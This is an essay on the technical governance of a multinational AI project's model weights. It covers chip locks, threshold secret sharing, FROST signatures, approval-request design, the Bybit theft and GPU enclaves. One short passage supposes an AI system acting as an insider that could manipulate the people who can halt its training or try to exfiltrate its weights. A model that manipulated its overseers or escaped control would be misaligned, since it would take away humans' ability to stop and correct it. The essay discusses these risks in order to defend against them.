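The vendor is on the list because of firmware. Anyone who can change a chip's firmware can switch off its other protections, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. That rule would stop A's engineers from changing the firmware themselves, but it would give great power to the manufacturer and to any government that can command it. Requiring several governments to approve firmware changes, as in Aarne and Petrie's scheme, would spread that power.

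A government could order a chip company to sign a firmware update that removes a lock. Governments already give orders to other technology companies. In June 2026, the US government cut off European users with a letter to Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the letter required a licence before the company's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from this rule for the more specialised model.

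Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving AI system as a kind of insider and leave specific defences to a later version. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the person who can halt a training run away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The officials who hold key shares should also be kept away from the model and should not rely on its advice about whether to approve its release.

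### What AI companies do already

At least one leading AI company, Anthropic, already uses two-person approval. Under measures it introduced in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and expected to tighten the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being caught.

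These measures were not meant to stop the adversaries that most worry the consortium. Anthropic excluded targeted attacks by states, insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process weights. Those are the people who use the two-person procedure. In the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic still described these protections as its baseline and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

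The research organisation RAND set out a scale of security levels for AI models in 2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. The post also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began.

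Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a successor to the top level of RAND's scale and want companies to be able to meet it by 2028 or 2029. The draft would require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, possibly with split keys, and at least two cleared people to be present in the secure rooms at all times.

This would help a company resist its own insiders and foreign spies, but it would not protect the members of a joint project from one another, because both approvers answer to the same authority, like the two officers in a missile control centre. The company's own security chief also certifies the site. The draft also raises the question of whether vetting staff properly requires government help. If it does, A's security services could decide who guards the consortium's weights.

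The draft is also hard to reconcile with sharing the computers among several countries. Each group of machines with direct access to the weights must stay in one facility, and any transfer too large for the restricted link must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training a model across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules. Keeping everything in one place makes theft harder, but gives the host state control of all the machines.

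### Matching the locks to the actions

In the table, "if the chips hold" means that A cannot open, replace or imitate the chips that enforce the rules. Today's commercial AI chips do not meet this condition because their makers' security designs do not cover physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues note. When the condition is not met, only the protection of stored weights works against the host.

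| Action | Most suitable lock | Strongest adversary resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Signed job order, backed by a chip licence | Host state, if the chips hold and it has no others |
| Continuing past a checkpoint | Encrypted checkpoints and a new job order | Host state, if the chips hold |
| Decrypting weights to run them | Encryption with a split key | Host state, while no readable copy exists |
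| Fine-tuning | Separate signed job order | Host state, if the chips hold |
| Copying weights to another site | Encryption for named chips, plus a limit on outgoing data | Host state, if the chips hold; the data limit alone stops only thieves, insiders and the AI system |
| Releasing the model to outside users | Signed job order and a network switch | Insider; a host that may use the model can pass on its answers |
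| Changing the enforcement software | Signatures from enough members as well as the vendor | Chip vendor under national orders, if it has built in no secret way around the check |

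## Turn votes and vetoes into a rule that keys can enforce

Most of the locks in the table depend on a split key. To enforce the consortium's 67-vote rule, the designer has to give each government its own secret numbers. These must be chosen so that any group with enough votes can use the key and no other group can, however good its codebreakers are.

### Splitting a key with a straight line

Padlocks are a poor way to enforce a voting threshold. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Every possible group of five needs a padlock that none of its members can open, and eleven people can form 462 such groups.

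Shamir's own method gives each person a single number. It works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and the holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, one each.

The dealer calculates modulo 17. As on a clock with 17 hours, the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again, so 17 becomes 0 and 18 becomes 1. The shares are:

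- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which becomes 4
- f(3) = 26, which becomes 9

The first two holders see the height change from 16 to 4 in one step along the line. That is a change of −12, which is 5 modulo 17, so the slope is 5 and one step back from 16 gives the secret, 11. The second and third holders see the height change from 4 to 9, which is also a slope of 5, and two steps back from 4 give −6, which is 11 modulo 17. The first and third holders see a change of −7 over two steps, which is 10 modulo 17, so they also get a slope of 5 and the secret 11.

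Acting alone, the first holder knows only that the line has height 16 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16. If it were 1, the slope would be 15, and so on up to a secret of 16 and a slope of 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down.

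The clock arithmetic is needed to stop a single share from leaking information about the secret. In ordinary arithmetic, the second share would be 21, which is the secret plus twice the slope. Twice a whole number is even, so the second holder would learn that the secret is odd.

To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n threshold, which lets any k of the n shares recover the key, needs a formula with powers of x up to k − 1. A real 256-bit key is a number of up to 78 digits, and the modulus is a prime number larger than the key. Each share is about as long as the key. With a three-of-five threshold, the holders can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key. The dealer in this example knows the whole key, but members can also create the shares jointly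 without a dealer.

### From votes to groups

Shamir suggests giving important people several shares. If signing a company cheque takes three shares, the president might hold three, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The consortium could likewise create 100 shares with a threshold of 67, and give A 40, B 20 and so on.

That would work, but the vote totals hide a much simpler rule. For the keys, all that matters is the access structure, the full list of groups whose shares together suffice. Simmons, in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, also uses the name "concurrence scheme", which describes the political purpose rather better. Five members can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and nine of these have at least 67 votes. Since adding a member never hurts, the designer only needs to list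 the smallest:

- A, B and C (75 votes)
- A, B and D (75 votes)
- A, B and E (70 votes)
- A, C and D (70 votes)

A belongs to all four, so it holds a veto. No group has between 66 and 69 votes, so a threshold of 66 or 70 would produce the same list, and negotiating over the difference would not change any key share.

Much smaller numbers produce the same list. A gets 5 points, B 3, C and D 2 each, and E 1, and a group needs 9 points. (Cryptographers call these points weights, but they are unrelated to a model's weights.) A, B and E have exactly 9, but A, D and E have only 8, as do B, C, D and E. These are the smallest whole numbers that work. With one key share per point, the consortium needs 13 shares instead of 100.

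### Building any rule from AND and OR

Points are only one way to write a rule. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, show how to make key shares for any rule in which adding a member never turns a sufficient group into an insufficient one. The designer writes the rule as a formula with AND and OR, then passes the secret, which is a number, down through it. The designer copies the number to every branch of an OR, and splits it among the branches of an AND into random numbers that add up to it.

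The consortium's rule looks like this:

A AND ((B AND (C OR D OR E)) OR (C AND D))

The secret is again 11, and the arithmetic is modulo 17. The outermost AND splits 11 into 6 for A and 5 for the rest of the formula. The OR passes that 5 to both of its branches. In the branch with B, the 5 splits into 12 for B and 10 for each of C, D and E, because 12 + 10 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. In the other branch, the 5 splits into 14 for C and 8 for D.

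| Member | Numbers it holds |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 10 and 14 |
| D | 10 and 8 |
| E | 10 |

A, B and E add 6, 12 and 10 to get 28, which is 11 modulo 17. A, C and D add 6, 14 and 8 and get the same total. Together, B, C, D and E can work out the 5, but without A's number every secret is still possible. The whole rule takes seven numbers, compared with 13 using points. A branch of the formula can also be a threshold, such as "any six of nine". Shamir's method then splits the number at that branch.

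Some reasonable rules do not fit a point system. Suppose A and B should be able to open a file together, and so should C and D, but no other pair. Benaloh and Leichter prove that no assignment of points can achieve this. A and B must reach the threshold together, so at least one of them must have half the points needed or more. The same is true of C and D. Those two members could then open the file together, which the rule forbids.

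Complicated rules can require large shares. The survey *Secret-sharing schemes* treats share size as the main problem, because in the known methods for general rules it grows exponentially with the number of members. Share size hardly matters for five states and a rule that fits on one line.

Both methods are linear, meaning the holders recover the secret by multiplying their shares by publicly known numbers and adding the results. In the straight-line example, the first two holders can compute 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which is again 11 modulo 17. With suitable encryption and signature schemes, linearity lets the holders use a key without ever assembling it. Each holder applies its share to the encrypted data or the message to be signed, and anyone can combine the partial results using the same multipliers. If the members instead assembled the key on A's machines, A could keep it permanently.

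### What a veto costs

If each member is unreachable 5% of the time, because of a holiday, a network failure or a coup, and these absences are independent, the consortium can meet its rule 94.5% of the time. That leaves it without a usable key for about 20 days a year. A plain three-of-five threshold could be met 99.9% of the time, which would reduce this to about ten hours a year.

A's veto accounts for nearly all of it. When A is present, the other four can supply what is missing 99.5% of the time, so the rule can be met 94.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.995). Both figures are probably too optimistic because absences cluster. A war or a large cyberattack would affect several governments at once.

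Losing a key share permanently is worse. If B's share were destroyed, A, C and D could still open the weights together, but each would then hold a veto. If A's were destroyed, nobody could open them. Giving A a veto therefore means that anyone able to destroy A's share, including A, can permanently lock everyone out of the model.

A can reduce the risk of accidents without giving up its veto by splitting its share among three offices, any two of which can use it. If each office is independently unreachable 5% of the time, A as a whole is reachable 99.3% of the time and the consortium can meet its rule 98.8% of the time. The offices would have to be in different cities, with separate staff and networks, for their outages to be close to independent.

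Shamir warned in 1979 that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". He pointed out that a threshold can let a large majority act and a large minority block action. The consortium has accepted some risk of paralysis to secure A's participation.

### The Security Council and the EU Council

States already use more complicated voting rules than the consortium's. A substantive decision in the UN Security Council needs the votes of nine of its fifteen members, including all five permanent ones. A points system can reproduce this rule by giving each permanent member 7 points and each of the ten others 1, with a threshold of 39. The permanent members and any four others have exactly 39 points. If one permanent member is missing, the remaining fourteen members have only 38.

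The same rule takes 15 key shares instead of 45 if it is written as "all five permanent members" AND "any four of the other ten". But the five vetoes make the key unreliable. If each member were out of reach 5% of the time, the Council could use its key only 77% of the time.

The EU Council, where national governments vote on European laws, has a harder rule. When the Union had 28 members, a proposal needed 16 states with at least 65% of the population. As an exception, 25 states were enough whatever their population, so three large states could never block a proposal by themselves. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, prove that no single set of points reproduces this rule. One of their examples compares four groups, using populations from 2014:

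| Supporters | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except France, the UK, Poland and Hungary | 24 | 64.8% | Fails |
| All except Germany, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and Sweden | 23 | 64.9% | Fails |
| All except Germany, France and the UK | 25 | 58.4% | Passes |
| All except France, Poland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Sweden | 22 | 71.3% | Passes |

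Each state is missing from the two failing groups as often as from the two passing ones. For example, France is missing from all four groups, and Germany is missing from one failing group and one passing group. The two failing groups therefore have the same combined points as the two passing groups, however the points are assigned. So no assignment of points can put both passing groups at or above the threshold and both failing groups below it.

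Requiring a proposal to pass several point systems at once also works badly. Kurz and Napel showed that the EU Council's voting rule would need at least seven systems, and Kober and Weltge (2020) raised the minimum to eight in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules*. Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019) had found in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* that 24 would be enough, but without the United Kingdom their method needs up to 1,362.

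If the designer can use OR as well as AND, three parts are enough: 16 states AND (65% of the population OR 25 states). All the difficulty comes from the 25-state exception, which adds only ten winning groups to the more than 30 million that already existed. A diplomat could easily add such a clause to satisfy one delegation without suspecting that it complicates the cryptography.

The population condition requires large weights too. The smallest whole numbers that reproduce it exactly add up to 29,265,662, of which Germany gets 4,659,052. Rounding the populations to the nearest thousand would be simpler, but it would change which groups win. The states would also need new shares whenever updated population figures changed the list of winning groups.

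### When the numbers get large

Blockchains (shared ledgers kept by many computers) have a similar problem, because participants' voting power often depends on how much money they have committed. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) converts such large numbers into a few "tickets". On the Aptos blockchain, 104 participants had 847 million points between them, and in one setting Swiper reduced these to 27 tickets. The reduction is so large because Swiper preserves the rule only approximately. In that setting, any group with less than a third of the points gets less than half of the tickets, but a group with more than a third may get more or less than half.

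This approximation would be unsafe for the consortium because it could let A open the weights alone. Giving A one ticket and everyone else none meets the condition, since every group with less than a third of the votes excludes A. It is also the solution with the fewest tickets, which is what the method is designed to find.

Tonkikh and Freitas can restore the exact rule by adding a vote. Members announce their votes first, and each honest member releases its key share only after counting enough votes. This works against a dishonest group with few tickets, but a group with enough tickets can skip the vote and use its own shares. In the consortium, A alone would have enough tickets to do this.

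*Cryptography with Weights* (Garg, Jain and colleagues) keeps the original points but shortens the shares. Under Shamir's method, a member with 40 points holds 40 numbers, each as long as the key. Under the new method, the member's share grows by only a few bits per point. However, the method requires a gap between the largest point total that must reveal nothing about the key and the smallest that must recover it, and that gap has to be roughly as large as the security level, commonly 128. If a rule has no such gap, a designer can create one by multiplying everyone's points by 128, but this also lengthens the shares, and most of the reduction in length is lost.

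Their protocol for joint signatures also assumes "semi-honest" members, who follow the instructions but try to learn more than they should. A state that had decided to defect would not follow the instructions.

Farràs and Guiot, in *Revisiting Beimel-Weinreb Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes*, keep the rule exact and the shares short by publishing extra data that is useless without enough shares. They translate the point system into a circuit of small thresholds. The circuit's size grows with the number of members times the number of binary digits in the threshold, or 28 × 25 = 700 for the EU's population condition, which is far more manageable than 29 million shares. However, Garg and colleagues doubt that an earlier scheme of this type could support joint decryption or signatures, because its shares lack the simple arithmetic of the linear methods. The members might have to reassemble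 the key to use it.

*Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity* (Goel, Sasmal and Wang, 2026) describes the newest approach, which would avoid that because the complexity of its joint encryption and signatures does not depend on the points. The method extends to any rule that a designer can write as a reasonably small circuit of ANDs and ORs, so it could in principle handle the EU's exception. But it needs a set-up that everyone trusts, and its encryption and signatures again assume semi-honest members.

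Five states with 13 points between them don't need any of these methods, but a project with dozens of members might, especially if it tied votes to money invested and the figures changed every year.

### What keys cannot express

Whether a split key works depends only on the shares that members supply. A member that votes against a proposal supplies no share, and neither does a member that cannot be reached. Many voting rules treat these two cases differently, and keys alone cannot enforce those rules.

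No access structure can enforce a rule that requires two thirds of the votes cast. If A, C and E vote yes, the motion passes with 65 of 65 votes when B and D stay away, but fails with 65 of 100 when B and D vote no. A, C and E supply the same key shares in both cases, so the weights would either open in both or stay locked in both.

By long practice, a permanent member of the Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution. This is hard to reproduce with a split key, because a permanent member that abstained by withholding its share would block the decision, just as a no vote would. It could instead supply its share with a signed statement that it was abstaining, but a government that wanted to tell its voters it had taken no part would find this awkward to explain.

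Diplomats also use silence procedures, under which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. A split key cannot work this way, because holders must submit their shares before it can be used.

These rules need a program that collects and counts signed votes for, votes against and abstentions before allowing the key to operate. Whoever controls the program can decide the result, so it needs as much protection as the key. It also has to receive every message, because under a rule based on votes cast, A could win by cutting off B and D. The consortium avoids this by requiring 67 of all 100 votes, so that an absent member counts the same as one that refuses.

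A split key also doesn't ensure that the members have met. A, B and E could open the weights without telling C and D. If the treaty promises every member notice and a chance to argue, the machines have to check for evidence of both before they accept the result.

### Forethought's keys and votes do not match

In the nine-founder project that Forethought proposes, any six founders could decrypt the weights. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes, so it cannot pass without the United States, which has 52%.

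The keys give the United States no such veto. The six-of-nine rule guards against American defection, as Forethought intends, but it also allows the other eight founders to defect from the United States. Those eight can form 28 groups of six, any of which could decrypt the weights against American wishes. They might well have somewhere to run the model too, because half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States.

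In the opposite direction, the main plan works, because a major decision also needs the agreement of six founders, and their key shares are enough to carry it out. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix drops the condition about founders and requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States could then win against all eight other founders with the support of non-founding countries that had 15% of the votes, but the winning side would hold only one of the nine key shares.

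The draft treaty could even let the United States win a two-thirds vote alone. Companies may buy some of the 23% of equity set aside for later members, but they get no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only the remaining 77%, the American 52% would be 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds.

The simplest repair is to require the United States and any five of the other eight founders. This gives the United States the same veto over the keys as over the vote, without letting it decrypt alone. But if each founder is out of reach 5% of the time, the repaired rule works 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% for six-of-nine. The other founders also could not recover the model if the United States withdrew or destroyed its share.

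The repaired rule still omits the requirement for two thirds of the votes. To include it, the designer would use AND to combine the six-of-nine threshold with a point system based on votes. Non-founding members would then need key shares too, because the nine founders have only 67% of the votes. If the founders held all the shares, losing even one small founder could leave the rest unable to decrypt anything.

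## Create the key shares and show key-holders what they approve

The consortium's rule calls for 13 key shares, five of them for A, and any nine are enough to use the key. If A's engineers created all 13 on one computer, that computer would briefly hold the whole key, and nobody could prove afterwards that it had kept no copy. The members can avoid this by creating the key together.

### A key that nobody has seen

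In distributed key generation, each holder splits its own secret among the others, and the key is the sum of those secrets. *FROST* (Komlo and Goldberg, 2020) describes a version that takes two rounds of messages.

Suppose B, C and D want a key that any two of them can use. The arithmetic is modulo 17 again, and their positions are x = 1, 2 and 3. Each secretly draws a random line:

- B draws 3 + 2x
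- C draws 6 + 9x
- D draws 2 + 11x

Each member then sends each of the other two the height of its line at the recipient's position. D receives 9 from B and 16 from C, and its own line gives 1. These add up to 26, which is 9 modulo 17, so D's key share is 9. B and C get 16 and 4 in the same way. The three lines add up to 11 + 5x, so the secret is 11, but no member sees that number.

A member could cheat by sending numbers that don't lie on one line, which would leave the others with useless shares. To prevent this, each member first publishes a disguised version of its line. B raises 8 to the powers 3 and 2, modulo 103, and publishes the results, 100 and 64. When D receives 9 from B, it works out 8⁹, which is 76 modulo 103, and compares it with 100 × 64³, which is also 76. If B had sent 10 instead, D would have got 93 and known that something was wrong. Anyone could undo the disguise in this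 example by trying all 17 powers, but no ordinary computer can undo it with numbers of the size used in practice.

Multiplying the three disguised secrets (100, 9 and 64) gives 23 modulo 103, which is the group's public key. A member that publishes last could also cheat by choosing a number that cancels out the others, leaving a public key whose private key only that member knows. Komlo and Goldberg therefore require each member to prove that it knows the secret behind its published number.

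All members must also see the same published numbers. Komlo and Goldberg suggest using a trusted server or adding a round in which members compare what they received. Five governments could simply read the numbers aloud in one room.

If a check fails, the process stops. Komlo and Goldberg would have the members investigate the failure before trying again, because a cheating member who could force endless restarts might keep doing so until the process produced a key that suited that member.

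### Storing the shares

Each member keeps its shares in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that use a key on request but don't release it. The module should carry out its owner's part of the key generation, so that the share never exists anywhere else. The members would be wise to buy from different manufacturers, because five modules with the same hidden flaw might produce a key that the manufacturer could guess. The key is the sum of everyone's secrets, so one sound random-number generator is enough to make it unpredictable.

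The consortium needs separate keys for training orders, decryption, deployment and changes to the enforcement software. Otherwise, somebody might pass off an approval for one action as an approval for another. Public-key encryption is too slow for files as large as the weights, so the chips encrypt the weights with a random symmetric key, then encrypt that key with the public key that matches the group's decryption key.

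Every member also needs a backup module in another city, under that member's own control. Keeping the backups in A's data centre would be convenient, but it would put the other members' key shares within A's reach. A backup can be stolen too, so it needs the same guards as the original. The member should test that it works before training starts.

### How the shares sign an order

With a threshold signature, the members can approve an order without bringing their shares together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, set out the most fully specified method, also known as RFC 9591. It has four steps:

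1. Each signer picks two random numbers for one-time use and publishes them in disguise.
2. A coordinator sends every signer the order and the full list of published numbers.
3. Each signer checks the order and uses its key share to compute a partial signature.
4. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the result against the public key.

Suppose B and C sign an order with their shares, 16 and 4. B's one-time number is 5 and C's is 4. These add up to 9, and 8⁹ is 76 modulo 103. Each signer feeds this 76, the public key and the order into a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Suppose the fingerprint is 3. B and C also need the multipliers that recover the secret from their shares, which are 2 for B and −1 for C.

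- B computes 5 + 2 × 16 × 3 = 101, which is 16 modulo 17.
- C computes 4 − 4 × 3 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17.

The total is 25, or 8 modulo 17, and the signature is the pair (76, 8). A chip in A's data centre can check it with the public key, 23, by calculating 8⁸ and 76 × 23³, which are both 61 modulo 103. If anyone changed the order, the hash would no longer be 3 and the two results would almost certainly differ. With the much larger numbers used in practice, the chance of a match is negligible.

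Each signer picks two one-time numbers to block an attack on earlier schemes, in which someone who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the replies into a signature on an order nobody had approved. In FROST, the signer multiplies one of its numbers by a hash of the order, the list of signers and everything they published, so replies from different sessions can't be combined in this way.

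A module must never reuse its one-time numbers. If it made three partial signatures with the same pair, an eavesdropper could solve three equations for three unknowns, one of which is the key share. A backup should therefore contain the share but no unused one-time numbers, or a restored module might use them a second time.

A single bad partial signature makes the combined signature invalid. The coordinator can identify the member that sent it and start again without that member, if the others still have nine shares between them. A dishonest coordinator can stall or make false accusations, but it can't forge a signature. FROST works with plain thresholds, so A's module would act as five holders.

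### Standards and quantum computers

Experts have reviewed FROST, but Connolly and colleagues state that it is not an internet standard. In January 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, invited designs for threshold signatures, decryption and key generation (Brandão and Peralta, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, 2026). It aims to build a public collection of specifications and code for experts to examine, which may lead to recommendations later.

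According to NIST, teams had previewed 60 entries, including FROST, by mid-October. Complete submissions were originally due by 19 October and a first report in about 2027, but as of 20 November NIST had still not confirmed the submission deadlines. A consortium founded now would have to choose its method before NIST reaches any conclusions.

FROST would also fail against a large quantum computer, which could recover the key from its disguised form. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing such methods. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that after 2030 the plan deprecates elliptic-curve cryptography, which FROST's recommended version depends on. At least three of the teams on NIST's list are working on threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

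The consortium needs quantum-resistant encryption more urgently than quantum-resistant signatures. Forged training orders become a danger only once somebody has a suitable quantum computer, and the members can replace their signing keys before then. But A already has the encrypted weights on its disks and can keep them until it can break the encryption. NIST's list includes several quantum-resistant schemes for joint decryption, all at the preview stage.

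Until one is ready, the members could use Shamir's method to split the ordinary key that encrypts the weights, since someone with too few shares couldn't recover the key with any amount of computing power. The members would send their shares to the approved chips under standard quantum-resistant encryption, and the chips would briefly assemble the key. The members would need another way to detect cheating during set-up, because a quantum computer could work out the secrets behind the published numbers.

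### The internet's root key

The closest working precedent protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers can check that an answer is genuine by following a chain of signatures that ends at a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, manages this key through its IANA department. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* explains that staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year and use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months.

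The ceremonies follow a published script, and ICANN streams them online. They take place at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Under the long-standing arrangement, seven volunteers at each site control access to the cards that activate the hardware security modules, and at least three of them must attend. Another seven volunteers hold cards for recovering the key from a backup, and five of the seven are needed to do so.

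The consortium could copy the script, the cameras and the outside witnesses, but it should not copy the way ICANN stores the key. Each module contains the whole root key, and the volunteers' cards only switch the module on. ICANN's staff control the buildings, so this protects the key from a rogue employee much better than from ICANN itself or the US government. If A's data centre held a complete key in a module that needed B's card, A would only have to break open the module to get the key without the card.

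ICANN replaced the root key in October 2026. IANA generated the new key in April 2024 and, according to its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, published it in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Many systems learn to trust a new key by observing it for a while under the old key's signature. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) expected that most people would not notice the switch, except perhaps where AI-written code had set up its own configuration.

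The switch took place on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan but that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, JPRS. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The consortium has far fewer machines to update, but it should also announce a new public key early and have the old key sign it.

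### What an approval request should contain

A valid signature proves only that enough members signed a particular string of data. The officials who use the key shares need to know what that string will make the machines do. A request to train a model could look like this:

| Item | Example | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Continue run 7 from checkpoint 12 | Using an approval for a test to start a deployment |
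| Fingerprints | Hashes of the code, the data list and the starting weights | Swapping the program after the vote |
| Compute limit | 10²⁶ operations | Turning a small experiment into a much larger run |
| Site | Named chips in A's main data centre | Moving the run to machines with weaker checks |
| Purpose | Internal research, no outside users | Misleading members about why the run is needed |
| Expiry | Seven days after approval | Using an old approval months later |
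| Request number | 118, valid once | Submitting the same approval twice |

The chips can check everything in the table except the purpose, which remains a promise.

Sastry and colleagues, who proposed joint signatures for training runs in 2024, pointed out that details of a run may be secret. A fingerprint identifies a program without revealing it, but an official who sees only the fingerprint can't tell what the program does. Each member could therefore send cleared reviewers to a joint facility to read the code, compute its fingerprint on their own equipment and send their government a short opinion. B's minister then wouldn't need to see A's training methods, although B's reviewers would see them and might remember them.

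Publishing the fingerprint of a short secret can reveal the secret. If A published a fingerprint of its planned spending, the others could compute fingerprints of likely figures until one matched. A can prevent this by appending a long random number to the figure before hashing it.

### Three valid signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed three authorised signatures, and the thieves got all three from the authorised signers without stealing any of their keys.

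The attackers started with Safe, the company whose website Bybit's signers used to manage the wallet. They broke into a Safe developer's computer and used the developer's access to change the website's code. The changed code worked normally for other customers and activated only when Bybit's wallet was used.

Two days later, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. The website showed them the correct address and amount but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. That transaction replaced the program controlling the sending wallet with one the attackers controlled. The devices did not display the transaction in a form that a person could easily read. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, later said that he had not fully checked the details on his device. The attackers emptied the wallet and, within minutes, removed their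 code from the website.

The three signatures offered much less protection than Bybit thought, because all the signers trusted the same web page. Ten signers looking at that page would probably have approved the transaction too. FROST would not have helped either, because Komlo and Goldberg's design assumes that every signer checks the message. Connolly and colleagues warn against signers who approve "arbitrary messages".

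Several remedies follow for the consortium:

- Each member should decode requests with its own software, on a device that the project's website cannot change.
- The security module should show every item of the request in plain words and refuse to sign anything it can't decode.
- Before signing, the members should compare fingerprints over a separate channel, such as a telephone call.
- The chips should reject a software change signed with the key for deployment. At Bybit, the same signatures could move money and replace the wallet's program.
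- A software change should take effect only after a few days, so that members have time to notice a mistake and stop it.

### Signers under pressure

An official who understands the request may still sign because somebody has threatened their family, and the signature will be as valid as any other. B can reduce this danger by requiring several officials in different places to activate its module, and by having the module notify B's government and wait a day before it signs. An official could also have a duress code that appears to work but raises an alarm. These measures don't help if B's own government gives in to pressure from A, because it will then order the officials to sign.

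Members also need a record of who approved what. A FROST signature doesn't provide one, since it looks the same whichever members signed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a suitable record, though for deciding who may restart a halted AI agent. The system records its evidence, and a named person adds a decision and reasons, then signs the whole record. A group version requires several different people to sign the same record.

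In Fernandez's tests, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts to pass a two-signature check with one stolen key. That is reassuring about the code, but the design explicitly excludes attackers who control a signer's key.

For the consortium, each official would sign such a record before using their member's key shares, and every member would keep a copy. If A later claimed that B had agreed to a deployment, B could produce the exact request its officials had approved. An official might sign under coercion, so the members need a way to mark an approval as disputed. They should also record refusals and the reasons for them, which may matter if A submits the same request again.

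## Choose how to protect the weights while they are in use

Even after enough members have checked and signed an order, A could copy the weights while they are in use, because the chips in its data centre need them in a form they can compute with. The members can run the model inside secure enclaves, spread each calculation over computers in several countries, calculate on encrypted numbers, or keep different parts of the model in different countries. Enclaves run closest to normal speed, but their security depends heavily on who owns the data centre.

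### How an enclave hides a model

The enclave has to cover both the server's ordinary processors (CPUs), which manage the machine, and its AI chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The CPU encrypts everything the protected program writes to main memory with a key that exists only inside the CPU. It also stops the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading that memory. A technician with full administrator rights would see only scrambled data.

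The weights then travel from the CPU to the GPUs. The chips encrypt every message differently, so identical data looks different each time and nobody can replay an old message (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The GPUs also disable debugging tools and destroy their keys when they reset.

According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), NVIDIA's GPUs block outside access to their own memory but don't encrypt it, which is why calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, so tapping it is harder than tapping a memory module that a technician can pull out.

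An enclave can now cover much more hardware than it could a few years ago. With NVIDIA's Hopper chips, a customer could protect eight GPUs together, but the traffic between them was unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. One rack can hold a very large model, but a frontier training run needs many racks, which must exchange data.

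Independent researchers have found some gaps in NVIDIA's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls it a major step forward but shows that it leaves some of the bookkeeping around the encrypted data readable, and that its proprietary components make it hard to analyse. Yin and Wang found a gap that matters more when the host is the adversary. On the Blackwell system they tested, the host runs the software that sets up the links between GPUs, and the chips' signed reports don't cover that software. B could therefore confirm that the GPUs were genuine without knowing how A had configured the links.

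### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on one machine with confidential computing on and off. Most of their tests used four or eight GPUs.

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering users, well-tuned software, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Short answers of 256 tokens, eight GPUs | About 14% |
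| Answering users with standard, untuned software | 30–40% |
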